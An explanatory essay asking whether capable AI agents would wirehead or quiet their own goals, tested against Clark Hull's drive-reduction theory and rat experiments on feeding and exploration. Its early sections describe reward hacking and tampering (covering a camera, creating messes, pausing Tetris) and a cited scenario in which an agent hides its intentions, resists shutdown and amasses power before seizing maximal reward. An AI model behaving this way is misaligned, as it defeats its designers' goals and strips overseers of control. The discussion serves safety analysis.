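# Would Capable Agents Quiet Their Own Goals? The Evidence from Drive-Reduction Psychology

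## The claim that a capable agent would quiet its own goals

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Chess programs and cleaning robots are agents, and so is an animal looking for food. Something inside an agent has to keep it working while its goal is unmet, and this can be called goal pressure. In a rat it may be hunger, and in a cleaning robot it may be a few lines of code that compare the floor's current state with the desired one and send the robot out again whenever they differ.

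Goal pressure normally ends when the agent reaches its goal. Quieting means lowering that pressure by some other means. For example, a person with a toothache can take painkillers until the tooth no longer seems urgent, instead of seeing a dentist. Some people expect a sufficiently capable AI system to quiet its goals by tampering with its own reward or no longer wanting anything, because either is easier than the work its designers intended. Their expectation matters for AI safety because the best-known worry in that field is that machines will pursue a goal too well. If capable agents tend to quiet themselves, powerful systems would more often fail to do what their makers wanted than endanger them.

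The idea also closely resembles the drive-reduction theory of the American psychologist Clark Hull, which was the leading account of motivation in the 1940s. Hull held that things are rewarding only because they relieve inner pressure.

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known form of the claim is a 2018 tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". A reward function is the part of a system that scores how well the system is doing, and hacking it means getting the score without earning it. Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the happily idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Despite its name, it has no definitions or proof, and *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's weblog, introduces the tweet as tongue-in-cheek.

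Bach was arguing against a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI whose only aim is to amass paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resists every attempt to divert it. Bach thought such a machine would foresee how long and difficult the job would be, and would make itself stop caring about paperclips.

Bach gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2018. He argued that a monk who spends twenty years in a monastery learning to generate pleasure in his own mind has hacked his reward function and no longer needs sex, a family or politics. But such people have no children, so evolution favours people who cannot change their own wants, and whose reward function is, in Bach's phrase, "wrapped into a big bowl of stupid".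 AI systems have not been through that selection. Bach asked how long people could hold a machine smarter than themselves to its task before it "opts out of its reward function", and wondered whether even cryptographic protection would stop a machine that can physically alter its own brain. He said nirvana seems to be "the obvious attractor" for any mind able to rewrite what it wants.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode *Joscha Bach* (2020), he later described meditators who learn to produce happiness at will and indulge in it. After a few months, he said, "it gets really old", and a crisis of meaning follows. This fits poorly with the theorem, because the meditators had done what it predicts and were still driven to move on.

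The idea predates the tweet, and Kottke's weblog also reprints an earlier version from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a fictional textbook sets out "Chapulier's Rule", the law of least resistance. According to the rule, a dull machine does what people tell it, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Some clever machines play stupid so that everyone will leave them in peace.

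Other people seriously defend a version of the claim. They hold that harmless wireheading is the most likely way for advanced AI to go wrong. Wireheading means raising reward by tampering with the reward signal or its inputs. They argue that any system clever enough to turn the solar system into paperclips is also clever enough to see that it could change the counter that records them. It could edit its own code, bribe a human to edit it, or feed its cameras false pictures. For any catastrophic plan, they argue, some form of wireheading is quicker and more likely to succeed, so a misdirected AI will probably choose that instead. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who doubts that sophisticated agents would behave like this, explains that such an agent would rewrite the code that reports its reward because it aims for the highest reported reward and this is the fastest and surest way to get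 it.

Some also conclude that reward hacking works as a safety valve, because a system that finds the shortcut early has no reason to become more intelligent. Safety research that closes off shortcuts could then do harm. Another conclusion is that advanced civilisations wirehead themselves, which would explain why nobody has seen any. All versions of the claim require that the shortcut attract the agent and that the agent leave the rest of the world alone after taking it.

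### Reinforcement learning in plain words

The language of reward comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and it may be close to random when training starts. The agent acts, and a program computes a number, the reward signal, that scores what happened. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely in similar situations and other actions less likely. After many repetitions, an agent that began by moving at random can learn to play a game well or tidy an office.

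*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) describes the reward function as a part of the training set-up that takes in information about the state of the world and outputs a real number, the reward. An agent with enough access could change the function, or change the number after the function has produced it.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a simple example of wireheading. An agent learns to write summaries, and its reward depends on some measure of their quality. It can raise the reward by writing better summaries, or it can wirehead by gaining control of the measurement and making it report higher scores.

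Reward hacking is a broader term than wireheading and covers any way of scoring well that the designers did not intend. Much of it involves no tampering with the scoring system. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) distinguishes wireheading from what he calls farming, where an agent exploits a loop in the world that keeps producing reward. For example, an agent that earns reward each time it picks up a key may keep dropping the key and picking it up again.

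None of this implies that a trained agent wants reward. The training procedure uses the reward signal to change the policy, and the finished policy may contain no representation of that signal. A designer can disconnect the reward function once training is over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) assumes that the agent will then keep trying to maximise the rewards its training led it to anticipate, even if they never come. That is a substantive assumption about what training produces, and the Lebowski theorem depends on a similar one.

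### Four responses to an unmet goal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Suppose there is a coffee stain on the office floor. The robot keeps working because its camera detects the stain and its program includes an instruction to remove stains. The robot could bring this work to an end in four ways.

| Response | What the robot does | The stain | Quieting? |
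|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | Mops the floor | Gone | No |
| Alter the signal | Covers its camera, so that no stain registers | Still there | Yes, if the robot then comes to rest |
| Drop the goal | Deletes the instruction, though the camera still shows the stain | Still there | Yes |
| Stop altogether | Switches itself off, with camera and instruction intact | Still there | Yes |

Amodei and colleagues discuss the case of altering the signal, in which a robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess "might simply close its eyes". This doesn't require cleverness. Tomasik mentions a light-seeking robot that stumbles on the robotic equivalent of a drug and ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever.

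Dropping the goal is different because the agent's picture of the world stays accurate. The robot still registers the stain but is no longer motivated to do anything about it. Bach described a human counterpart on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021). He said that in certain meditative states, people disentangle themselves from their motivations one at a time. They can lose jealousy without much harm. Later only love remains, and after that only an interest in finding structure in what they perceive. When that goes too, "reality falls apart and becomes white noise and you fall asleep". Bach concluded that a mind must keep some commitment to how things ought to be, or it will stop running.

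A favourite example of an agent stopping altogether is a program that paused the video game Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Kottke, in a passage quoted in *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018), counted such behaviour as the Lebowski theorem in action, while conceding that these agents "didn't necessarily hack their reward functions". The program gave up if its goal was to play Tetris well, but if its goal was only to avoid losing, it succeeded and didn't quiet its goal at all. We therefore can't classify an agent's response until we know which goal it had, and that may not be the goal its designers intended.

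Much reward hacking falls outside the three kinds of quieting. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create messes to have something to clean. Its designers would be no happier with it than with the robot that covers its camera, but this robot keeps working, because each new mess restores the pressure to clean that it had just removed.

### Idle agents and busy ones

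In the serious version of the claim, whether the agent is "harmless" depends on what it does after it gets its reward. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, compares wireheading to reaching into an agent's head and pushing up a counter that records how satisfied it is. The outcome could be benign if the AI then stopped doing anything, but it could be a serious problem if a powerful AI acted to make sure that nobody put the counter back. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats kept busy pressing a lever to send current into their own brains.

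Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable agent would stay busy. Their agent cares about future reward and discovers where in memory its reward is stored. Writing a large number there would be enough to perform perfectly at every future task, but the humans in charge would probably notice and shut the agent down, ending the reward. Long before it tampers, the agent therefore has a reason to protect itself, hide its intentions, and gather enough power that nobody can interfere. Only then does it give itself the maximum reward "until the end of time". Amodei and colleagues raise a related concern that an agent rewarded according to a person's judgement has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

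Suppose an agent can receive at most one unit of reward per second and cares about the total. If it tampers with its reward at once and people switch it off a minute later, it collects 60 units. If it can hold them off for a year, it collects about 31.5 million. Such an agent always has more to gain from defending itself. A second agent cares only about having no goal pressure left. It has none once it has tampered, and it will have none after someone switches it off, so it gains nothing from another year of operation. Both agents wirehead, but only the second quiets itself, and the harmless version of the Lebowski theorem is a prediction about agents of that kind.

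### The argument from drive reduction

An agent that cares only about getting rid of pressure closely resembles the animal in Hull's theory. In that theory, an unmet need, such as a lack of food, produces an inner state of arousal called drive, which pushes the animal to act. Events are rewarding because they reduce this arousal, an effect called drive reduction, so food matters to a hungry animal as a means of relief. A hungry rat that finds food in the left arm of a maze learns to turn left because eating the food brought relief.

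If learners in general work like this, the case for quieting needs only a few steps:

1. What a learner seeks, underneath its particular goals, is relief from goal pressure.
2. Relief is worth the same however it comes about.
3. Among the routes to the same relief, an agent takes the cheapest one it knows of and can manage.
4. For a sufficiently capable agent, lowering the pressure directly is cheaper than reaching most goals that anyone would want to give it.

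It follows that a sufficiently capable agent will quiet its own goals. The last two steps of the argument depend on the agent's capability. A rat cannot turn down its hunger directly, so it has to find food. An AI system that can read and edit its own code might be able to turn down its goals directly. On this argument, animals keep working toward their goals largely because they can't do anything easier.

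Metoyer also begins by observing that relieving a drive such as hunger usually benefits the organism, but that an intervention can relieve the drive directly without benefiting the organism. He uses this only to motivate experiments on artificial agents and makes no claim about evolved drives.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a current safety proposal, describes wants in a similar way. It suggests that developers give an AI whatever unintended things it wants that take little to provide, such as a guaranteed high score, as long as it isn't caught undermining their control. People who have eaten find it easier to attend to other things, and an AI with its score assured might likewise attend to being helpful. The proposal also gives the example of a hungry dog, which will work for its trainer while that is the best way to get food but is much less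 inclined to help if there is a spilled stash nearby. It warns that satiated systems might "try less hard", which is what one would expect if an unmet want had been motivating them. The developers satisfy the wants here, so the agent is not quieting itself, but the proposal does assume that some of an AI's wants stop driving its behavior once they are met. It treats other possible wants, above all a desire for long-term power, as much harder to satisfy.

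Contrary to the first premise, learners may be drawn toward particular things, with relief being at most part of what motivates them. Psychologists call an outcome that attracts a learner an incentive, as opposed to a pressure that pushes it to act. An agent drawn to paperclips in this way would not get what it wants by ceasing to care about them. Experiments can help determine which description fits animals better, and Hull stated his position precisely enough for other psychologists to test.

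## Hull's theory of drive and reward

Hull set out his theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) and revised it until he died in 1952, the year *A Behavior System* appeared. He wanted laws of behaviour that resembled the laws of physics. A National Academy of Sciences memoir quotes his conclusion, reached by about 1930, that psychology's primary laws take the form of "a moderate number of ordinary equations".

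### From need to habit

In Hull's theory, a need is a departure from the conditions an organism requires to survive, such as too little water or too much heat. The idea came from physiology, where Walter Cannon's *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) had popularised the term homeostasis for the way the body keeps blood sugar, salt and other quantities within a healthy range. Hull regarded behaviour as another means to the same end. Dewey (2007), in *Hull's Theory*, gives the example of shivering to get warm and, if that fails, putting on a sweater. Another forerunner was Sigmund Freud's constancy principle, the idea that the mind works to keep its level of excitation low, or at least steady.

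Suppose a rat has gone a day without food and is now in a box where pressing a lever delivers a pellet. Its need for food produces drive, and drive makes it active. Its behavior depends on innate and learned connections between stimuli and responses, so it may sniff, climb and gnaw before it happens to press the lever. When it eats the pellet, its drive falls, and this strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. Hull called such a connection a habit. The next time the rat is hungry in the box, it presses the lever sooner.

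Need and drive are separate in this cycle because they fall at different speeds. Food takes hours to reach the cells that lack it, which is too late to strengthen a particular lever press, but hunger subsides much sooner.

Hull wavered over whether the reward was a fall in the need itself or a fall in the drive stimulus, meaning the local sensations that go with a drive, such as hunger pangs. Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, compares the wordings in the 1943 book. In one chapter Hull preferred the drive stimulus, but in the formal postulate, a hundred pages later, he returned to the need. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, his revision of November 1949, the postulate referred to a drop in "the receptor discharge characteristic of a need", roughly the signals from the sense organs that register the need.

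Whether reward is a fall in need or in the sensations that need produces matters a good deal for quieting. A drug that abolished hunger pangs but had no food value would not be rewarding if reward is a fall in need. If reward is a fall in the sensations, the drug would be as rewarding as a meal, and an animal that could easily get it should learn to take it. Only the second version supports the premise that relief is equally rewarding however it comes about.

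### Drive multiplied by habit

Hull gave habit strength, *H*, a formula:

*H* = 1 − 10^(−*iN*)

Here *N* is the number of rewarded trials and *i* is the learning rate of the individual animal. Hull estimated *i* at 0.0305 in one experiment, according to the textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*. At that rate a habit has a strength of 0.07 after one rewarded trial, 0.50 after ten, 0.75 after twenty and 0.94 after forty. Each reward adds about 7 per cent of the difference between the habit's current strength and the maximum of 1. In Hull's theory habits never weaken. If the food stops coming and the rat gives up, Hull explained this as a separate inhibition that has built up against the habit.

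A strong habit does not produce action by itself. The tendency to respond, *E*, also depends on drive, *D*:

*E* = *D* × *H*

Brown's *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961) illustrates the formula with an experiment by Koch and Daniel. Their rats learned to press a bar for food after 22 hours without eating, then ate their fill before the test. The median rat of 32 pressed only once before going five minutes without another press. In Brown's arbitrary units, the habit has a strength of 5 and the hungry rat's drive is 10, so the tendency to press is their product, 50. A large meal might lower drive to 1 and the tendency to 5, which may be too weak to produce a press. At zero drive the tendency is zero, however well the rat has learned. If Hull had added the two quantities, the tendency would be 15 in the hungry rat and 5 in a rat with no drive, so a rat that didn't need food would still have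 a third of the hungry rat's tendency to press for it.

The rat with no drive has forgotten nothing, much like the cleaning robot that drops its goal.

The two parts of Hull's theory supply what the harmless version of the Lebowski theorem requires. The agent is drawn to the shortcut because it relieves drive, and it then does nothing more because it has no drive left.

Hull's theory also includes a reward for stopping. He proposed that every response leaves behind a little "primary negative drive", which resembles fatigue, makes the animal less likely to repeat that response and fades with rest. Because stopping brings relief, cues present when the animal stops can become connected to not responding. The animal can therefore learn to stop a particular activity, but this gives it no reason to stop everything else.

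In these equations, drive multiplies the strength of every habit by the same number, so the stronger of two habits stays stronger at any level of drive above zero. If two habits have strengths of 10 and 5, a drive of 4 produces tendencies of 40 and 20, and a drive of 2 produces tendencies of 20 and 10. Hull thought that a need releases substances into the blood, which carries them to the nerves involved in every habit, so hunger would strengthen even a habit learned in thirst. Sensations such as hunger pangs help to determine which habit the animal uses.

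### Hours of hunger

To test the equations, experimenters had to vary drive, usually by changing how long a rat had gone without food. According to *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, Hull stated the relation between drive and time without food only casually in 1943, as *D* = *f*(*h*), where *h* is hours of deprivation, and left experimenters to work out the details.

His main evidence for multiplication came from lever-pressing experiments by Stanley Williams and Theodore Perin. Hungry rats first earned food by pressing, some only a few times and others many times. The experimenters then cut off the food and counted how often each rat pressed before giving up. Williams tested rats after about 22 hours without food, and Perin tested others after about 3 hours. At both levels of hunger, rats that had earned food more times also pressed more times before giving up,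 up to a limit that was much higher for the hungrier rats.

Multiplying drive by habit strength predicts this pattern. With Hull's learning rate of 0.0305, habit strength is 0.30 after five rewards and 0.99 after seventy. If drive is 4 after 3 hours and 10 after 22 hours, the two groups differ by 1.8 units after five rewards and by about 6 after seventy. If drive and habit were added instead, the difference would be 6 units throughout.

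Brown reports a larger experiment by Yamaguchi that covered a wider range of hunger. Yamaguchi used five groups of 36 to 66 rats and kept each group at one level of deprivation during both training and testing. The count ended when a rat went two minutes without pressing.

| Hours without food | Mean presses after the food stopped |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9 |
| 12 | 15.8 |
| 24 | 24.4 |
| 48 | 32.2 |
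| 72 | 40.0 |

Hull drew on Yamaguchi's work for his 1949 postulate about hunger. According to the postulate, drive rises steadily for about 3 hours, levels off, climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours, and then declines as starvation weakens the animal.

The figures show that hungrier rats persist longer, but not why. Brown raises the possibility that the hungrier rats had formed stronger habits, since each group was as hungry in training as in testing. Or hunger may mostly have kept the rats from getting distracted, as an experiment by Cotton suggests. Cotton timed rats running down an alley after 0, 6, 16 and 22 hours without food, and the hungrier they were, the faster they ran. But when he excluded the runs in which a rat did something else on the way, such as stopping to sniff, hunger made little difference to their speed.

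The evidence is also unclear at zero drive, the case that matters most for quieting. Gondra recounts that Perin found rats with no hunger left still pressing, and that this troubled Hull until he decided that other drives, which food does not satisfy, could be keeping them active. But those drives should also have kept Koch and Daniel's rats pressing, and those rats hardly pressed at all. Brown suggests that a very full rat has a tendency to rest, which competes with pressing. An experimenter can remove a rat's hunger but not every other need it might have, so neither experiment shows what an animal does with no drive. Hull was extrapolating from his equation when he predicted that it would do nothing.

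### Learned drives and strong stimulation

Much of what animals and people do has no obvious connection to a bodily need. Hull explained this behavior by proposing that new drives and rewards can be learned. If a buzzer regularly precedes a painful shock, it comes to produce a secondary drive, which we would call fear, and escape from the buzzer becomes rewarding. Something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes a secondary reward, and money is the usual human example.

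Secondary rewards helped to explain why rats in some experiments learned well even though they had to wait before eating. This was puzzling because a reward is supposed to strengthen what the animal has just done. In his dissertation research at Yale, which Hull advised, Perin argued that the feeding compartment and the presence of the food had served as secondary rewards during the wait.

A determined defender of the theory can find a secondary reward almost anywhere, but the theory limits what can count as one. A secondary reward gets its power from its past association with relief, so an animal without that history should not respond to it, and its power should fade if relief no longer follows.

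Neal Miller, a psychologist in Hull's group at Yale, proposed a stronger version of the theory with his colleague John Dollard in 1941. They argued that any stimulus becomes a drive if it is strong enough, and that a fall in its strength is a reward. In their view, hunger is a drive because it is strong stimulation from inside the body. Loud noises, bright lights and electric shocks are also drives because they are strong stimuli, whether or not they harm the body.

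Experiments on escape fit this version well. Amsel gave two groups of 28 rats all the food and water they wanted, then put them in an alley with an electrified floor that led to a safe wooden box. Both groups quickly learned to run to the box, and the group that received stronger shocks ran faster. Campbell and Kraeling got a similar result with three strengths of shock, although by the end of training the groups differed little, perhaps because all the rats were running as fast as they could. Brown, who describes both experiments, warns that a strong shock can also make a rat crouch, in which case more drive would produce slower escape.

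These experiments show that relief from pain can be a powerful reward, but they cannot establish Hull and Miller's much broader claim that every reward is relief. Miller's version is easier to refute because it implies that an animal will never work to make a strong stimulus stronger.

### The incentive term

In Hull's 1943 theory, a bigger reward produced a stronger habit. Leo Crespi's experiments showed that reward size must also affect behavior in another way. Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for food, giving some 64 pellets a run and others 4, and then switched both groups to 16. The rats whose reward had shrunk slowed down immediately, and those whose reward had grown sped up far more than the gradual growth of a habit could explain.

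Hull's equation had no way to produce the slowdown. Habits never weaken, so a smaller reward could only make them grow more slowly. Nor had drive changed, since a rat does not become less hungry because there is less food at the end of the alley. Hull therefore added an incentive term, *K*, which increases with the amount of food:

*E* = *D* × *K* × *H*

In Hull's 1949 postulates, *K* rises with the weight of the food, but each extra gram adds less than the one before. The full equation also includes a multiplier for the strength of the stimulus that sets off the response and another that shrinks the longer the reward is delayed. By then, Hull had also given up the idea that a larger reward produces more learning.

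With the new term, Hull conceded that what an animal expects to get affects how hard it works, even when its drive stays the same. This was close to the position of his rival Edward Tolman, who explained behaviour by what animals expect. Hull had already written in a notebook from 1941–43, quoted by Gondra, that his system was failing on the motivational side and that Tolman's emphasis on incentives might be the main difference between them.

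It was still a limited concession. Learning continued to require relief, and because Hull multiplied *K* by *D*, the finest food could not move an animal without drive. Kenneth Spence, who developed the theory alongside Hull, took a further step and added the two:

*E* = (*D* + *K*) × *H*

If habit is 5, incentive is 2 and drive is zero, Hull's formula gives a response tendency of 0, and Spence's gives 10. In Spence's version, an animal with no drive can still act because the reward attracts it. An agent built that way would not necessarily stop acting after reducing its drive to zero. The prediction that such agents would become idle and harmless therefore depends on a detail of Hull's formula that Spence, his closest ally, rejected.

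### Why the theory persuaded people

Psychologists could make calculations with Hull's theory and test it. The 1949 version has eighteen postulates and twelve corollaries, many with equations. Hull reported that he had partly dropped one earlier postulate because experiments had shown it was wrong, and he expected to have to revise the rest too. As late as 1961, Brown thought the theory was "probably the most useful theory of motivation we possess", and knew of no other that had prompted so many experiments.

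The theory also made good biological sense. *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (Hull, 1937) had started from Darwin and the survival value of adaptive behaviour. An animal that repeats whatever relieved its needs will tend to stay alive, even if it understands nothing about nutrition.

The precision was partly misleading, though. Dewey describes how researchers responded to failed predictions by adding variables, removing others and adjusting the numbers. Such changes could rescue a particular curve. They could do less for the central claims, that all reward comes from relief and all action from drive, and those claims rule out four kinds of observation:

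1. Reward without relief: an animal learns to do something for an outcome that lowers no drive and has no history of accompanying relief. If this happens, learners want more than relief, and the argument that a capable agent would quiet itself loses its first premise.
2. Relief without reward: a response promptly lowers drive, and the animal does not become more likely to repeat it. Relief would then not be worth the same by every route, and an agent might have no interest in a shortcut that merely removed its goal pressure.
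3. Activity without need: an animal goes on exploring or working when it has no unmet need and no learned drive. Lowering goal pressure would then not be enough to make an agent idle. This is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, since a defender can always suggest a drive that the experimenter overlooked.
4. Reward that raises drive: an animal works for something that leaves it more aroused than before. This would be the most damaging result for Miller's version, and an agent like that might seek out the very pressure that the quieting argument expects it to remove.

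## Behavioural experiments on feeding, taste and exploration

A meal tastes good to a hungry rat, fills its stomach and ends its hunger. When these effects occur together, nobody can tell which of them makes food rewarding, so experimenters separated them. Some gave rats taste without nourishment, or nourishment without taste. Others watched whether well-fed animals with nothing to gain stopped doing things.

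### Sweetness without calories, sex without climax

Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, so drinking it does not reduce a hungry rat's need for food. On Hull's theory, a rat should therefore learn nothing when saccharin is its only reward. In 1950 Fred Sheffield, a psychologist at Yale, and his colleague Thornton Roby found that hungry rats did learn under these conditions.

Sheffield and Roby argued that the response of hungry rats to saccharin does not fade, as it should if sweetness were only a secondary reward. A defender of Hull might call sweetness a secondary reward because a rat's first food, its mother's milk, is also slightly sweet. Hull accepted that saccharin could not meet a need for food, but according to *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, he replied in 1952 that the solution puts some bulk into the stomach, which eases the sensations of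 emptiness. Plain water also does this, yet rats work harder for saccharin.

Sweetness without calories is still a poorer reward than sugar. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) tested a modern relative of the secondary-reward idea, that sweetness owes its appeal to the energy that usually comes with it. Taste alone made animals prefer a solution and drink more of it. But it was much less effective at strengthening a response, and the animals' responding did not increase over time as it did for sucrose. So the defenders may have been partly right about why sweetness stays rewarding, but they still have to explain why an animal would prefer it at all when no relief follows.

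In 1951 Sheffield, Wulff and Backer removed relief in a different way. They put male rats that had never mated in the start box of a maze, with a female in heat at the other end. A male that reached her could mount her, but the experimenters took him away before he ejaculated, so he was aroused without being relieved. Hull's theory predicts that he will learn nothing, or even learn to stay away. But the males that were eager to mount learned to run to the female, while those that showed little interest learned much less.

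The difference between eager and indifferent males is not strong evidence against Hull, who would also expect a rat with a weaker sex drive to run less readily. The fact that the eager males learned at all is harder to explain with his theory. Mounting could not have been a secondary reward, because they had not mated before and so had no past relief to associate with it. If each mounting had briefly eased some sensation, the males should have come away calmer, but the procedure was meant to leave them aroused.

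Sheffield concluded that the act of eating, drinking or mating is itself the reward, and that performing it more vigorously is more rewarding. This explains both experiments, but it does not explain why animals learn when they have nothing to eat, drink or mate with, as some did in the next experiments.

### Food that bypasses the mouth

If food is rewarding because it relieves hunger, a hungry rat should find milk about equally rewarding whether it drinks the milk or receives it through a stomach tube. Neal Miller, who had helped devise the strong version of drive-reduction theory, tested this with Kessen in 1952. They trained hungry rats in a T-maze, where the animal must turn left or right. One group drank milk as a reward, a second received milk through a stomach tube, and a third received salt water through the tube.

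Rats that drank milk learned fastest and responded most strongly, followed by rats that received milk by tube, and then by rats that received salt water by tube. Both tube-fed groups had the same discomfort and the same amount of fluid in the stomach, so the milk must have been rewarding for some reason other than taste. This part of the result favours Hull and counts against Sheffield's idea, since the tube-fed rats neither ate nor drank. It also rules out bulk as the explanation for saccharin's appeal, because salt water is bulky too. But drinking the milk was clearly more rewarding than receiving it by tube. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how hungry rats walked slowly to where they expected milk in the stomach and ran to where they could drink it. They may have been slow partly because they disliked the tube.

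Other experimenters let rats feed themselves by pressing a bar that sent liquid food into the stomach. In 1962 Epstein and Teitelbaum appeared to show that rats would do this readily. When Garvin Holman tried to repeat the result a few years later, he failed. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, explains what had gone wrong. Epstein and Teitelbaum had refrigerated the food, because it spoiled easily, and had delivered it through a tube that ran down the nose and throat. Every press had therefore cooled the rat's throat. Holman varied the sensations that came with the food and published the results in 1968:

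| What the rat got for pressing | Did it press? |
|---|---|
| Cold food through a tube in the nose and throat | Yes |
| Warm food through the same kind of tube | Much less |
| Food through a tube under the skin, which bypassed the mouth and throat | Much less |
| Food in the stomach, from a retractable bar that the rat had little chance to lick | No |
| Food in the stomach together with weak saccharin in the mouth | Yes |
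| Weak saccharin alone | No |

A few rats fed themselves without any taste or cooling, but Holman noticed that they licked and gnawed the bar as they pressed and "looked as if they were 'eating' the bar". The retractable bar prevented this, and the rats stopped pressing. The saccharin and the food were enough only when given together. Holman concluded that food in the stomach probably makes whatever the animal feels in its mouth at the time more rewarding, rather than rewarding pressing directly.

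Berridge notes that some other experimenters did get rats to work for stomach feeding, but the effects were weak. In one case the rats pressed for only about 30 per cent of the calories they would normally eat, even though pressing more would have brought more relief.

Trojniar and Cytawa (1976) first let rats press for eggnog that they could drink, then sent the eggnog straight to the stomach. The rats pressed vigorously in the first session but gradually gave up over the next nine, much like rats that received water or nothing. Rats that received morphine through the tube kept pressing. Delivery to the stomach can therefore sustain pressing, although eggnog delivered this way did not. The results don't support a simple conclusion about shortcuts, because the rats lost interest in a direct route to relief from hunger but kept using a direct route to a drug. The experiment does not settle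 whether the morphine attracted them or relieved some discomfort caused by earlier doses.

Food in the stomach has a more reliable effect on which flavours animals like. Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, then immediately put eggnog into their stomachs. On alternate days they drank a different flavour and received water instead of eggnog. When he later offered both flavours together, the rats took about 65 per cent of their fluid from the one paired with eggnog, although the preference lasted only for the first 20 minutes. He presented the experiment as a test of Hull's hypothesis, and the result seems to support it modestly.

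Later work from Sclafani's laboratory casts doubt on this success. Sclafani and Nissenbaum reported in 1988 that rats with unlimited food came to take 96 per cent of their fluid from a flavour paired with a starch solution in the stomach. Though not short of energy, these rats showed a much stronger preference than Holman's hungry rats, and it persisted through many days without starch. Hungry mice also learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose the body cannot use as fuel, but not one paired with fructose, which the body can use. If a fall in the need for energy were the reward, these results should have been reversed. Sclafani attributes the difference to an intestinal sensor that binds glucose but not fructose. The gut apparently detects particular substances that tend to accompany nourishment, and detecting them is rewarding even if no need has fallen.

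The best recent evidence for Hull's view comes from experiments by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues, in which hungry mice learned to lick a dry metal spout when each lick sent a little fat into the stomach. The mice licked less when the mixture was richer, which kept their calories per hour roughly constant. Sclafani confirmed that mice will lick for fat and glucose in this way. He also thinks Holman would have objected that a spout, like a bar, is something to lick. As of 2016, nobody had tried the experiment with a retractable bar.

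The feeding experiments support the view that relief is a reward, but a weak one that works mainly in combination with a taste or some other sensation. Bodily need can still change what animals choose. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, recounts how the psychologist P. T. Young gave rats a choice between sugar, which they like, and the milk protein casein, which they don't. When the rats needed protein, they stuck to their old habit of choosing sugar, but in a new maze they formed a habit of choosing casein.

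### Hunger as a cue and food as a cue

Hull's theory also implies that an animal without a need should stop eating. Berridge describes an experiment in which dogs received a full day's calories directly into a vein but could also eat. They ate their usual amounts on top of the infusions and soon became obese. Anyone who identifies drive with the sensations of hunger can reply that food delivered into a vein leaves the stomach empty. That reply doesn't work for Hull's other version, in which drive depends on the need itself.

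Learned drives present another difficulty. If animals can learn hunger as Hull thought they learn fear, a rat should become hungry and eat more in a place where it has often been hungry. Berridge reports that this typically does not happen, and that rats do not drink more in a place where they have often been thirsty. But if a hungry rat has repeatedly eaten in the presence of a cue, that cue can later make it start eating when it is no longer hungry. A cue for water makes thirsty rats much more active, as though they were searching for it. The animals therefore respond to cues for food and water but very little to cues for the deficit, which is not what we would expect if the deficit drives them. Berridge's explanation is that hunger acts mainly by making food more attractive.

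Myers and Miller ran into the same problem in 1954. They were looking for a learned drive based on hunger, which might push well-fed rats to enter a compartment where they had once been fed. The rats did learn to touch a door that opened the way to the other half of a two-compartment box. But they learned this without ever having found food there, so a learned hunger drive could not be the reason. They learned the new response merely to explore the other half of the box.

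### Mazes, puzzles and windows

Psychologists had known for decades that rats explore, but had mostly regarded it as a nuisance. Glickman's doctoral thesis reviewing this work, *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (1958), quotes a complaint from 1911 that curiosity leads rats into "every crook and corner" of a maze they are supposed to be learning. In 1918 Karl Lashley ran 49 rats through a simple maze with food down one path and a dead end down the other. On the first run, 25 of them found the food. On the next run, only 8 of those 25 went back to the side where they had just eaten and 17 tried the other, even though a reward should have made them more likely to repeat the successful turn.

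Hull could attribute such changes of direction to the fatigue-like aftereffect of each response, which would make a rat that had just turned right less ready to turn right again. In the early 1950s Montgomery and Glanzer separately tested this in a cross-shaped maze. They started each rat from the south end on one run and from the north end on the next, and it could go to either the east or the west arm. A rat that starts in the south and turns right goes east. If it is tired of turning right, it will turn left when it starts from the north, which takes it east again. If it is tired of the east arm, it will turn right again to go west. The rats consistently went to the arm they had visited less recently, even though this meant repeating the same turn.

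Rats also explore more thoroughly than they would by chance. When Wingfield and Dennis offered rats four routes to food, 43 per cent of them tried all four routes in four runs, compared with about 9 per cent expected from random choice. Since every route led to food, the rats got no extra food by varying their route.

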